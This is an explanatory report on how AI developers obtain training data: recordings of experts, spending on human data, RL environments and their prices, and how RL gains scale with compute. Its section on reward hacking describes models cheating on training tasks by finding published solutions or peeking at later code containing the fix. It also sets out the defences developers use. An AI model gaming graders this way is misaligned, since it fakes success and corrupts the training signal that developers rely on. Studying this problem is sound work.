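Rejection sampling can't supply examples of work that a model never gets right, but a developer can record people doing that work and train the model to imitate them. These recordings, called recorded task data, have to include what the person saw at each step and what they did next. The person's reasons are useful too, but many recordings lack them.

AI companies buy several other kinds of data from the same experts, often through the same agencies. Suppose an analyst has to forecast a shop's sales in a spreadsheet:

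| Kind of data | Example | Does it show how she worked? |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded task data | Every screen, click and formula from opening the sales figures to saving the forecast, including a wrong formula and its correction | Yes |
| Finished work product | The completed spreadsheet | No, only the result |
| Preference rating | Her opinion that one model's forecast is better than another's | No |
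| Grading criteria | Her list of requirements for a good forecast, such as allowing for Christmas | No |
| RL task | The request, the raw figures, a copy of the spreadsheet program and a grader | No, the model has to find its own way |
| Log of ordinary product use | Her messages to a chatbot that makes the forecast for her | Only how she directs the model |

Experts can spend a long time on tasks without anyone recording their work. Epoch AI describes an RL environment with a copy of Excel, where the grader compares the model's table with a reference solution. An expert may need an hour to produce that solution, but the grader uses only the answer. Experts also helped to create the more than 1,000 tasks in OpenAI's GDPval, a test covering 44 occupations. They had an average of 14 years' experience, and many of the tasks take several hours, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and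 RL for science*.

A screen capture with keystrokes and mouse clicks is recorded task data because it shows both what the person saw and what they did. A contractor's old spreadsheet doesn't qualify, even with the original request attached, because its formulas show only the final calculation and not the other methods the analyst may have tried first. A recording of an expert thinking aloud counts if she is doing the task at the time and the developer also captures her actions. If she explains the task the next day, her account is closer to a textbook and will probably leave out most of her failed attempts.

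Product logs can also be recordings of people working, even though nobody commissioned them. One example is a code editor's log of every change that a programmer makes by hand. SemiAnalysis credits user data with helping Cursor and Windsurf, which make AI code editors, to post-train competitive models without the resources of a leading lab.

A long recording doesn't necessarily contain the long tasks in AI 2027's forecast. An eight-hour recording of somebody answering emails may contain only a hundred short tasks.

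### Imitation and compounding errors

In imitation learning, the developer trains the model to choose the same action as the person in the same situation. The loss for one recording is

−log p(a₁ | o₁) − log p(a₂ | o₁, a₁, o₂) − …

where oₜ is what the person saw at step t, aₜ is what they did, and p is the probability the model gave to that action. This is the same loss as in pretraining, with actions in place of the next word.

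A model can imitate each step well and still fail at long tasks. Suppose it takes the right step 99% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the task. The chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To do tasks ten times as long with the same success rate, the model has to make about a tenth as many errors per step.

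The calculation assumes that the model is equally reliable at every step, but a model trained by imitation can become less reliable after a mistake. The recordings show situations that skilled people get into, and a wrong step can take the model into one they would have avoided. It then has no example to follow and is more likely to make another mistake. Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the expected number of mistakes can therefore grow with the square of the task's length. In the worst case, every step after the first mistake is also wrong. A model that is 99% reliable until its first mistake would then get an average of 37 steps out of 100 wrong, compared with one if it always recovered immediately. Over 200 steps, the average would be 114.

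If a model makes a mistake on 1% of its steps and every mistake ruins the task, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes before they do any damage, only 0.1% of its steps ruin the task, and that chance rises to about 90%. A model may therefore learn more from a recording that includes an engineer's wrong guess and how she ruled it out than from a demonstration without mistakes. But experts don't make all the mistakes that models make. For example, an engineer who knows where her files are won't look in the wrong folder, so recordings of her work won't show a model how to recover from that mistake.

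One solution is to let the model attempt the task and ask an expert what she would do in the situations it reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell turned this into a method called DAgger in 2011. It gives the model examples where it needs them, but requires more of the expert's time after each round of training. In RL, the model practises in the situations its own actions lead to, so it can learn to recover from mistakes without an expert if the grader is good enough.

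### Learning from video without keystrokes

People have published far more video of computer use than recordings with keystrokes. OpenAI found a way to use such video in *Video PreTraining* (Baker and colleagues, 2022), which taught a model to play the game Minecraft:

1. Contractors played the game for about 2,000 hours while software recorded the screen, keys and mouse.
2. The team trained an "inverse dynamics model" on these recordings to infer each action from the video before and after it.
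3. This model labelled about 70,000 hours of Minecraft video from the internet with the actions that the players had probably taken.
4. The team trained another model on the labelled video to choose the next action from what had happened so far.

Labelling actions is easier than predicting them because the labelling model's input includes what happened next. If a block breaks, the player was probably pressing the attack button. Predicting the attack beforehand requires some information about what the player wants. A fairly small labelled collection is therefore enough to make a much larger one usable, in this case about 35 times larger.

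After further training with RL, the model could sometimes make a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft, which takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions. Most mistakes in Minecraft are easy to correct, as when a player turns slightly too far and turns back. If any mistake ended the attempt, a model that got 99.99% of its actions right would complete a task of that length only 9% of the time.

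Researchers have since applied the idea to ordinary software. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) extracted about 1.5 million steps from 39,000 tutorial videos on YouTube. Pretraining on these steps raised a model's success rate on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer tasks, from 9.3% to 15.8%. In 2026, the start-up Standard Intelligence announced FDM-1, a model for using computers. The company says it trained a labelling model on 40,000 hours of contractors' recordings and used it to label 11 million hours of screen video.

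At $100 an hour, 40,000 hours of recordings would cost $4 million, a thousandth of what OpenBrain spends in a year. If training on public video labeled by a model worked for long professional tasks, a company could get much of the benefit of recordings without spending billions. But public video may not be a good substitute. Tutorials are often short, and their makers have an incentive to cut out mistakes. Few people publish video of a confidential merger or a three-day search for a bug. The labels can also be wrong, and a model can infer that somebody clicked a button without inferring the reason.

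### Where the $4 billion comes from

Kokotajlo and Lifland give a one-line calculation for OpenBrain's spending:

20,000 full-time workers × $100 an hour × 2,000 hours a year = $4 billion a year

This buys 40 million hours of work, or five million recordings if each task takes eight hours.

The hourly rate is reasonable for experts but high for contractors in general. According to ForkLog, about 20% of the contractors at Labelbox, which supplies specialists to AI developers, earn more than $90 an hour, and nearly 10% earn more than $120. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) gives a range of $20 to $200 an hour for typical AI trainers, and $70 to $120 for machine-learning experts in listings by Mercor, a large supplier of experts to AI companies.

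The calculation leaves out the agency's share. Mercor pays contractors about two-thirds of its revenue, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese article about the company's finances. At that rate, a worker who earns $100 an hour costs the AI company $150 an hour, and the same 40 million hours would cost $6 billion. If the budget stayed at $4 billion, it would cover those hours at a wage of about $67 an hour.

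### What AI companies spend on human data

Mercor's chief executive has publicly confirmed its valuation. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, announced in November that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. He gave no figure for revenue. Most figures for spending and revenue come from leaked documents, unnamed people or rough estimates:

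- The whole industry spent more than $10 billion on training data in 2025, according to estimates from investors and insiders in The Verge's *Feeding the machine*. About five companies accounted for the vast majority. The article warns that there are no good statistics.
- OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and RL environments in 2025 and $8 billion in 2030, ForkLog reports. It also mentions a rumour that Anthropic might spend up to $1 billion in a year on building and running virtual applications for training.
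- OpenAI forecast $500 million in one year for acquiring training data, and less later, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*.
- Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from makers of foundation models. The figures come from financial documents described by Weinberg and Hornstein, in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*.
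- Handshake, a job site that now also supplies AI trainers, has increased its annualised revenue from AI training from $550 million to nearly $1 billion, according to Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*.

The figures for OpenAI conflict, perhaps because they cover different things. "Acquiring training data" could mean licensing existing collections, while the larger budget includes experts and environments. Adding the suppliers' revenues to the developers' spending would mostly count the same money twice.

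If five companies had split $10 billion equally in 2025, each would have spent $2 billion on all kinds of data. OpenBrain spends twice that on recordings alone. Spending has since grown. Mercor earned 70% more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and told investors it expected annualised revenue of $2.8 billion by the end of the year. A leading company could therefore be spending close to $4 billion a year on human data by January 2027. OpenAI reportedly plans slower growth, from $1 billion in 2025 to $8 billion in 2030. At a constant percentage rate, its spending would be about $2.3 billion in 2027 and wouldn't reach $4 billion until after 2028.

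The number of workers is also well below the forecast. Two-thirds of Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 is about $410 million, which at $100 an hour would pay for roughly 4,100 full-time workers across all of its customers and every kind of work it sells. Around 30,000 professionals use its platform each week, according to beSpacific. That is more than OpenBrain's 20,000, but if they share the work of 4,100 full-time employees, they average only about five and a half hours a week.

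### How much of the money buys recordings

No published figure separates recordings from the rest of this spending, but descriptions of the work suggest that most of the money goes to other things. Hornstein and Weinberg describe lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs who grade models' answers. Mercor has paid experts up to $200 an hour to fill in forms and write reports, according to *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*. In his November announcement, Foody describes Mercor's business as evaluations, post-training and environments. He doesn't mention recordings, though "post-training" could include them. Mercor has also bought Deeptune, whose team spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in.

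OpenAI's best-known effort to collect real work gathers finished products. OpenAI and Handshake asked contractors to upload files from past or current jobs, such as code and presentations, along with the original request, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, relaying a Wired report. OpenAI provided a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" to help them remove private information. These files show a model what a client asked for and what a professional delivered, but not how the contractor did the work. They could also supply the task and the reference answer for an RL environment.

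There is good evidence that AI companies spend billions of dollars on human expertise, but not that any one of them spends billions on recordings.

### Employers that record their staff

A company can also record its own employees. The clearest confirmed case is Meta's Model Capability Initiative, which from April 2026 recorded mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots on American employees' computers (TechRadar, *‘Simply by doing their daily work’*). A Meta spokesperson told LeadDev that models needed real examples of how people use computers (*Meta is watching workers’ clicks and keystrokes to train AI*, 2026).

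The stated aim was limited to skills for short steps. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) quotes an internal announcement saying that models were good at research and coding but still struggled with things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. But software that records all day will also capture long projects, and a developer could later divide the recordings into tasks.

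Meta employees could not opt out of the programme at first, and more than 1,800 signed a petition against it. They worried that the software would capture passwords and immigration documents, and some feared that Meta would use the data to replace them. In June, Meta let employees pause the recording for 30 minutes at a time and added limited exemptions for people with sensitive work, according to HNGN's *Meta Scales Back Plan To Track Employee's Computer Activity* (2026). Later that month, an engineer found that the data, including private conversations, was accessible across the company. *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026) reported the programme's suspension on 22 June. Meta has said there was no indication that employees had accessed the data improperly.

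The programme was still suspended in September, and Meta indicated that participation would be optional if it returned. Business Standard reports that Meta hasn't said whether it trained any models on the data, and Token Runner found contradictory accounts. Meta is confirmed to have recorded its staff to train models, but not to have trained any models on the recordings.

Even a short programme can collect many hours of recordings. If Meta had recorded 40,000 employees for 40 hours a week during the nine weeks its programme ran, it would have collected 14.4 million hours, more than a third of what OpenBrain buys in a year. The number of employees is only an illustration, and much of the time would have gone on emails and meetings, but Meta would have paid no extra wages. A company could match OpenBrain's quantity of recordings while spending far less, so the forecast could be essentially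 right even if its price is wrong.

Some AI researchers also record themselves. In a September 2025 column for The Information, *Researchers Record Their Work So AI Can Do Their Jobs*, Rocket Drew described researchers who hoped that future models would learn their jobs from transcripts of every meeting and a record of every decision made on a computer. This recording is closer than Meta's programme to OpenBrain's aim of automating AI research, but the researchers themselves say the benefit lies in the future.

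### Whether demand will last

One reason to expect AI companies to keep paying people for data is that established companies have little interest in sharing data that would let others automate their business. *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share* explains that AI developers can instead hire former employees who know how the work is done. Confidentiality still limits recordings more than other kinds of expert work. A former banker can describe how to value a company or write a test about it, but he can't record himself using his old employer's systems. He would need an invented case and a copy of the software, and a developer that supplied both would have built much of an RL environment.

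Plenty of work also remains to be recorded. Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States, each with tasks that nobody has tested models on, and points out that companies do the same task in different ways. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year, partly to reach Chinese model developers, according to two people cited in The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Mercor (2025) argues that teaching a model to file taxes is a fixed cost, because the model can then do it an unlimited number of times. This can justify a high price for a recording, but it also means that the developer doesn't need to buy recordings of the same task again. Longreads similarly observes that each of the workers' jobs lasts only until a model can imitate them.

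Demand can also shift quickly between kinds of worker. In September 2025, Elon Musk's xAI dismissed at least 500 of its AI tutors because it no longer needed most of its generalists, and said it would hire more specialists. Mercor expects makers of foundation models to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, though this is because it hopes to sell more to other businesses. A columnist in The Information argues that data start-ups lack a lasting advantage over competitors and that their boom may soon end. But AI companies could stop using a particular start-up and still buy as much data from its rivals, or collect it themselves.

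The strongest reason to doubt demand for recordings is that RL may be a cheaper way to learn the same skill. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* gives an example in which one attempt at a task uses 500,000 tokens and costs $7.50. Recording an expert on an eight-hour task at $100 an hour costs $800, the price of about 107 attempts. If the model succeeds more often than once in 107 attempts, it can produce a successful example for less than the expert can. If it succeeds once in 1,000, an example costs $7,500 and the recording is much cheaper. The comparison leaves out the cost of building the task and its grader, which is considerable for long tasks. Mechanize, which sells RL tasks, argues that developers should spend more on good tasks because computing is expensive. That argument applies less to recordings, since imitation doesn't require dozens of attempts at every task.

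RL can also go beyond what people have demonstrated. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* recommends it for tasks that have no good examples to copy. A model that only imitates experts is unlikely to find a method that none of them use. This matters to a company that wants its models to be better at research than its staff. But recordings are more useful than RL when the model almost never succeeds, or when people can do the work well but can't write a test for it. A company might therefore buy recordings to get a model started on a new kind of task, then switch to RL once the model succeeds often enough. Its spending on recordings would then depend on how quickly it finds new tasks that its models can't do.

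## Tasks and environments for reinforcement learning

To move from recordings to RL, a developer needs tasks for the model to practise on. The January 2027 passage of *AI 2027* forecasts an "ever-expanding suite of diverse difficult tasks". Developers can already produce tasks in large numbers, but it is harder to make them varied and difficult and to build graders that a model can't fool.

### One environment, part by part

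The Chinese company DeepSeek printed one of its training tasks in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on an open-weight model. In the task, a traveller wants an itinerary for three days, starting from Hangzhou. It has four parts:

- Starting state: a database of cities, hotels, restaurants, attractions and transport, which an AI agent filled with data it found or generated.
- Tools: 15 functions that the model can call. One lists all the hotels in a city, for example, and another submits the finished plan.
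- Instructions: no city, hotel, restaurant or attraction may appear twice, and the second day has a budget that depends on the hotel. If the room costs 800 yuan or more, the two meals together have to cost less than 350 yuan, both restaurants need at least four stars, and the attraction has to cost less than 120 yuan. The rules are looser for cheaper hotels.
- Grader: a Python function that checks the submitted plan against the rules.

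Checking a plan is much easier than finding one, because the grader has to look at only one of the many possible plans. If the database had ten cities, each with 20 hotels, 20 restaurants and 10 attractions, there would be 760,000 ways to fill a single day and more than 10¹⁷ ways to fill three.

*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) defines an environment as a set of possible states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. A task adds a reward and a point at which the attempt ends, so one environment can support any number of tasks. According to Epoch AI, a copy of a program such as Excel may support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one. The number of environments is therefore a poor measure of a suite's size. The number of tasks is a better measure, but it doesn't show how diverse the suite is, because a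 thousand tasks could all involve planning similar trips.

### The useful range of difficulty

A model learns nothing from a task if all its attempts fail, as explained earlier. The same is true if they all succeed, because every attempt then earns exactly the average reward. If the model succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of n independent attempts includes both a success and a failure is

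1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate | Chance of a mixed group, 8 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 3% | 22% | 86% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 8% | 47% |

The developer pays for the attempts whether or not the model learns from them. If the model solves a task 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight attempts will contain no successes, and the model will learn nothing from those groups. Several people whom Epoch AI interviewed wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the rate reaches about 70%. A group of 64 attempts would still nearly always include both successes and failures at that rate, so the reason is presumably that the model has more to learn from harder tasks.

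If a model never solves a task, the task may be very hard or impossible. Having another expert solve it without seeing the answer can show that it is possible. DeepSeek used a simpler filter for tasks made by its agent, keeping only those the model solved at least once in 100 attempts. This removes impossible tasks but also some useful ones, since a task with a true success rate of 1% has a 37% chance of being discarded.

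The limits are less strict if the grader gives partial credit, since it can then rank attempts even when none fully succeeds. Imitation learning avoids the limits altogether, because a single good solution is enough to train on.

As a model improves, its tasks get easier and it eventually stops learning from them. A developer has to keep adding harder ones to continue training, so "ever-expanding" is one of the safer parts of the forecast. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, an investigation of companies that sell training data, finds that environments lose value as models get better, so sellers try to reach as many customers as possible quickly.

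### What the suites contain

*DeepSeek-V3.2* gives an unusually clear breakdown of the tasks DeepSeek used for training agents:

| Kind of task | Number | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Finding information by web search | 50,275 | Real search tools, questions written by models |
| Repairing software | 24,667 | Real problems and repairs from GitHub |
| Mathematics, logic and data science with code | 5,908 | Real software, problems from existing sources |
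| General use of tools, such as planning a trip | 4,417 | Environments and questions both made by an AI agent |

The total is about 85,000 tasks, and nearly 60% of them are searches. The general tasks are the most varied but make up only 5%.

By September 2026 DeepSeek was training on a much larger scale. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) mentions demand for millions of sandboxes at once. The number of tasks is smaller, because many sandboxes can run attempts at the same task. With 64 attempts per task, a million sandboxes would cover fewer than 16,000 tasks. The developers used standard training methods and attribute essentially all of the post-training gains to data and environments that were larger, more varied and easier to check.

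The first reinforcement learning tasks were in mathematics and coding. Epoch AI expected coding to remain one of the two main areas in the near future, alongside office work such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. Coding tasks are becoming more like an engineer's job, with a project tracker and an editor as well as a failing test. For office work, environment builders copy programs like Slack, Salesforce and Gmail. SemiAnalysis describes combining them so that somebody can message the model during a coding task to ask for a change. The role of mathematics may be shrinking, partly because practice at it seems to help less with other work.

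Developers also build tasks for narrower fields. *Micius-Flash* (2026) turned expert-reviewed work scenarios from the semiconductor industry into environments. *QUEST* (2026) trains agents to search for facts and write reports with citations, using only synthetic tasks. Some public environments involve AI research, such as training a small language model as fast as possible, which fits the forecast's "research tasks".

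The head of product for agents and RL environments at Scale AI, which supplies training data, told Kantrowitz (2026) in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that more than half of the company's training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier.

Reports on Chinese models may be a fairly good guide to the environments that leading American companies use, because some of them are the same. ChinaTalk cites reports that Chinese developers buy the same products that Anthropic and OpenAI have bought, since these are known to work. At least nine American suppliers sell some kind of training data to Chinese developers, for roughly half a billion dollars. The overlap is partial because American companies also pay for exclusive environments.

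### Builders and prices

The best public information on prices comes from Epoch AI, which collected answers from 18 people at start-ups and AI developers around the beginning of 2026.

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the ordinary price |

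An expensive copy can still be good value if it supports enough tasks. A $300,000 copy that supports 300 tasks adds $1,000 to the cost of each.

Specialised start-ups build many of the environments. One of them, Bespoke Labs, raised $40 million in July 2026 from investors who included insiders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Mercor, Surge AI, Handshake and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now sell environments too. AI developers also have their own teams, which avoids paying a supplier's margin and keeps training priorities secret. For coding tasks, suppliers spend heavily on companies' private code, including old bugs and engineers' fixes, so more bugs are available than those public on GitHub.

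People in the industry told Epoch AI that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work. One founder said the managing and checking kept his company from selling more. Another interviewee complained that most people who copy websites produce something too buggy to be useful.

### The case for far more tasks

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, argue that RL needs to expand as pretraining once did. GPT-3 could do many tasks without separate training for each because OpenAI had trained it on a huge and varied collection of text. Barnett and his coauthors expect models trained in thousands of varied environments to adapt to new tasks in a similar way.

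They estimate how much practice this would take:

1. DeepSeek's R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, a person would need about six years to do them without a break.
2. The RL stage used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. A run with a thousand times as much, comparable to the pretraining of leading models, would need about 6,000 years of tasks.
3. Future runs may repeat tasks more or less often than R1 did, so they round the figure to 10,000 years.

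Ten thousand years is 88 million hours, or 11 million eight-hour tasks. Even if each of DeepSeek's 85,000 tasks took a person eight hours, they would total only 78 years. At $200 to $2,000 per task, 11 million tasks would cost $2 billion to $22 billion, and tasks that long probably cost more than average.

Barnett and colleagues propose "replication training", in which the tasks are made from existing software. The developer gives the model a detailed specification and has it write a program that behaves exactly like a reference program. For a tool that encrypts files, the grader could run both programs on thousands of files and compare the results. Software is plentiful, and the grader doesn't have to judge style. But good tests take considerable engineering, and programmers don't often have to copy a program exactly. Barnett and colleagues also doubt that the method would teach management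 or planning outside software.

Two months later, the same authors made a different argument in their Mechanize essay on cheap RL tasks. At $7.50 per attempt, 64 attempts at a task cost $480, and using the task in five training runs brings the total to $2,400. They argue that it makes little sense to spend that much on computing for a task that cost $100 to make. In August 2025 they predicted that within about a year developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task and move away from tasks that software generates cheaply. About six months after the prediction, the usual price range in Epoch's interviews was still lower.

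The computing cost is disputed. On the AI Alignment Forum, jsd supports an estimate of $10 to $1,000 per hard coding task, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. At the low end, a cheap task would waste little money on computing. Mechanize sells environments, so it also has a commercial interest in developers buying more of them or paying more for each.

The number of environments a developer needs depends even more on how well training transfers to work the model wasn't trained on. Scale AI's product head told Kantrowitz that some generalisation happens but with "fundamental limitations". If practice at expense reports also helps with insurance claims, one set of environments can serve both. Otherwise, the developer has to build a set for every kind of work, and each set is worth less.

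### Reward hacking as a limit on supply

The people Epoch AI interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. To hack the reward, a model may search the internet for a published solution or, in a coding task, look through later versions of the code that already contain the programmer's fix. Epoch gives no rate for such cheating, but finds that models have become better at avoiding it over the past year.

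Even a low rate of cheating can do serious damage on hard tasks. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts cheat successfully. If the model also solves the task honestly half of the time, about 2% of the rewarded attempts are cheats, but if it solves the task honestly only 1% of the time, half of the rewarded attempts are cheats. Rejection sampling with weak checkers has a similar problem, but RL can make it worse as training continues, because each rewarded cheat makes further cheating more likely. The best graders are therefore needed for hard tasks, which are also the tasks an expanding suite needs most.

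Cheating by models reduces the number of usable environments. The K2 Team, for example, rejected many coding environments that had passed validation, though some may have been rejected for reasons other than cheating. Other teams design environments to block particular shortcuts. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes removing the test files that trigger a bug, so that the model has to work from a written description of the problem.

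DeepSeek's process for coding tasks shows how much checking a single environment can take. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, one AI agent designs the task, and another builds it and removes traces of the solution. Several more agents then attempt it. An inspector reviews the environment and the attempts for mistakes and opportunities to cheat. A repair agent fixes what the inspector finds, and the task goes through verification again. DeepSeek also monitors tasks after they pass, because new attempts can reveal faults that earlier ones missed.

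A sound grader can also be too narrow. Many different code fixes may pass the same tests, even though an experienced engineer would prefer some of them to others. Training on the tests alone rewards all of these fixes equally, so it doesn't teach the model to produce the better ones.

### Models that build their own tasks

If people build environments too slowly, models can do some of the work. DeepSeek's agent made the trip-planning task, and it followed the same steps for thousands of others:

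1. It collected data for a kind of task and stored it in a database.
2. It wrote the tools.
3. It proposed an easy task, along with a solution and a grader, and revised them until the solution passed.
4. It made the task harder and updated the solution and grader, again and again.

The solution could use only the tools, so it showed that a model with those tools could do the task. This process also lets a model create tasks that it usually can't solve, because it adds the difficulties one at a time and already has an answer. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that on a sample of 50 tasks, the model DeepSeek used to create them succeeded 12% of the time on the first attempt. GPT-5 succeeded 62% of the time, and 82% with four attempts.

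Models can now generate about as many tasks as DeepSeek's whole suite contains. *SynthTools* (2025) generated 6,800 environments with 79,925 tasks, using a language model to simulate the tools. Developers can also reuse working environments, as *IQuest-Q1* (2026) does by changing the task, making it harder or adding a fault. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which agents deliberately break a working computer system so that another model can practise repairing it.

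Generating tasks with models can cost very little. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026), models generated command-line tasks from 136 existing environments, and 105 tasks were accepted. Generation cost $113.66, or $1.08 per accepted task, excluding testing. The usual price for a task in Epoch's interviews is roughly 200 to 2,000 times as much.

Tasks that are cheap to produce are often shallow, however. The same study measures a task's depth in turns, and in each turn the model acts and sees the result. The researchers compared 35 of their tasks with earlier ones from the same environments. Of the earlier tasks, 26 had a depth of 1 and only one had a depth of more than 10, while all the new tasks had a depth of at least 20. The comparison included only tasks that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash could solve, which was about half of the new ones. Still, the result suggests that models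 can build deeper tasks if researchers design the process to produce them.

Making a task bigger may not make it much harder for a model that can write programs. In *ProgAgent* (2026), an agent built each task at four sizes by adding data to the task's environment. With ordinary tool calls, DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance of solving a task at least once in eight attempts fell from 95% at the smallest size to 42% at the largest. When the model could write programs to call the tools, its chance stayed above 87%, which suggests that much of the extra difficulty was repetitive work that a short program could do.

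Generated environments also have bugs. *Agent World Model* (2026) introduces 1,000 generated environments and reports a manual inspection of their bugs. It attributes 44% of the bugs to unusual inputs that the software didn't handle, and another 14% to operations that broke the database's rules. Such bugs could make a model fail a task despite a correct approach, and training would then push the model away from that approach.

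DeepSeek goes further and trains its models to make better tasks. It rewards them for correctness as well as difficulty, because a broken task is also difficult. The company considers their ability to do this "far from perfect". It also makes new environments from sessions, shared voluntarily by employees and outside partners, in which its models failed. DeepSeek can therefore keep adding tasks aimed at its models' current weaknesses, which is close to what "ever-expanding" means in the forecast. Its approach is also a counterexample to Mechanize's prediction that developers would turn away from automatic generation.

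Models were thus building environments in large numbers well before the full automation of coding, which *AI 2027* treats as a precondition. But unlike the scenario's environments for research taste, the examples here are mostly repairs, searches and tool use, where a program or a set of criteria can judge the result.

### Video games

The clearest error in these forecasts concerns games. In his 2021 scenario, Kokotajlo expected developers to create AI agents by training language models on games, starting with Diplomacy. He told Collier in 2026 that this was "totally wrong" as an account of how agents arrived. Developers had instead built custom environments with mathematics, coding and web research problems. He did correctly predict that they would combine language models with the RL methods behind game-playing programs.

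He seems to have noticed the problem by 2025. In the discussion under *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a reply that is evidently his lists the changes he would make to his predictions for 2025 and 2026, and the first is less emphasis on video games, both as a product and as training. Yet *AI 2027*, published the same year, puts "lots of video games" first in its list of tasks.

Public evidence for the revised prediction is weak too. None of the four groups of tasks in *DeepSeek-V3.2* consists of games, and Epoch AI doesn't mention games among the fields that environments cover. When games come up, the model often has to build one. *Micius-Flash* describes generating tasks in game development, and Barnett and colleagues list games among the software that a model could learn to copy.

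Developers can easily train models on games. Hugging Face's *Environments*, a catalogue of open environments, lists classic Atari games and the game library OpenSpiel alongside coding tools, but it doesn't show which environments the leading companies use.

Processing images takes a lot of compute, which Kokotajlo says he overlooked in 2021 and which still makes games less attractive for training. At ten images a second and 30 tokens per image, an hour of play takes about 1.1 million tokens, twice what Mechanize expected for a long coding attempt. Reading small text on the screen would take many more. Text-based and board games don't require image processing, but coding and office tasks can also teach long sequences of dependent decisions, and customers will pay for those skills directly. A leading company may still train on games privately, for example to improve how its models handle unfamiliar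 situations, but this would confirm the forecast only if the company used a lot of games.

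## How far reinforcement learning improves with more compute

New tasks are only worth building if training on them keeps improving the model. *AI 2027* assumes that it does, since in its scenario OpenBrain trains Agent-2 with RL almost continuously. This seemed reasonable in 2025, because DeepSeek had spent only about $1 million on the RL stage of R1, and R1's reasoning had improved steadily with more training. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* therefore expected much better results soon, once the leading companies spent more. Researchers have since measured how the gains change with compute, mostly on mathematics problems and with models far smaller than the best ones.

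### Predicting the second half of a run

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest published study. The researchers used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour) and combined the best existing methods into a recipe called ScaleRL. Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion weights and about 53,000 mathematics problems, including 1,000 kept for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each test problem 16 times, and its pass rate was the share of correct attempts. The set of problems was fixed, so training with more compute meant repeating the same problems more times.

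They fitted this formula to the results:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (Cₘ/C)ᴮ]

- R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of training.
- R₀ is the pass rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling, which the pass rate would approach with unlimited training.
- Cₘ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises.

The curve is a sigmoid, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then flattens. For the largest run, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to predict pass rates over the next 50,000. The measured rates stayed close to the prediction.

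The fitted values for this run were A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and Cₘ = 10,909 GPU-hours. They give the following shares of the total gain, A − R₀:

| GPU-hours | Share of the total gain | Added by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 6,250 | 28% | |
| 12,500 | 56% | 28 points |
| 25,000 | 80% | 25 points |
| 50,000 | 93% | 13 points |
| 100,000 | 98% | 5 points |
| 200,000 | 99% | 2 points |

Near the ceiling, each doubling of compute shrinks the remaining gap to about 31% (1/2^1.7) of its previous size. The doubling from 12,500 to 25,000 GPU-hours brought a quarter of the total gain, while the doubling from 100,000 to 200,000 would use eight times as much additional compute and bring less than a fiftieth of the total gain.

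The table also shows that the team's prediction, though correct, was easier than it sounds, because the model had already made 93% of its gain after 50,000 GPU-hours. Even if the model had started from a pass rate of zero, the curve allowed a rise of only about 3 percentage points over the next 50,000, and the team's estimates of the ceiling are uncertain by about 2 points. The team made a similar prediction for a larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, but by the team's own fitted curve that model had also made about 90% of its gain by 16,000.

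### What raises the ceiling

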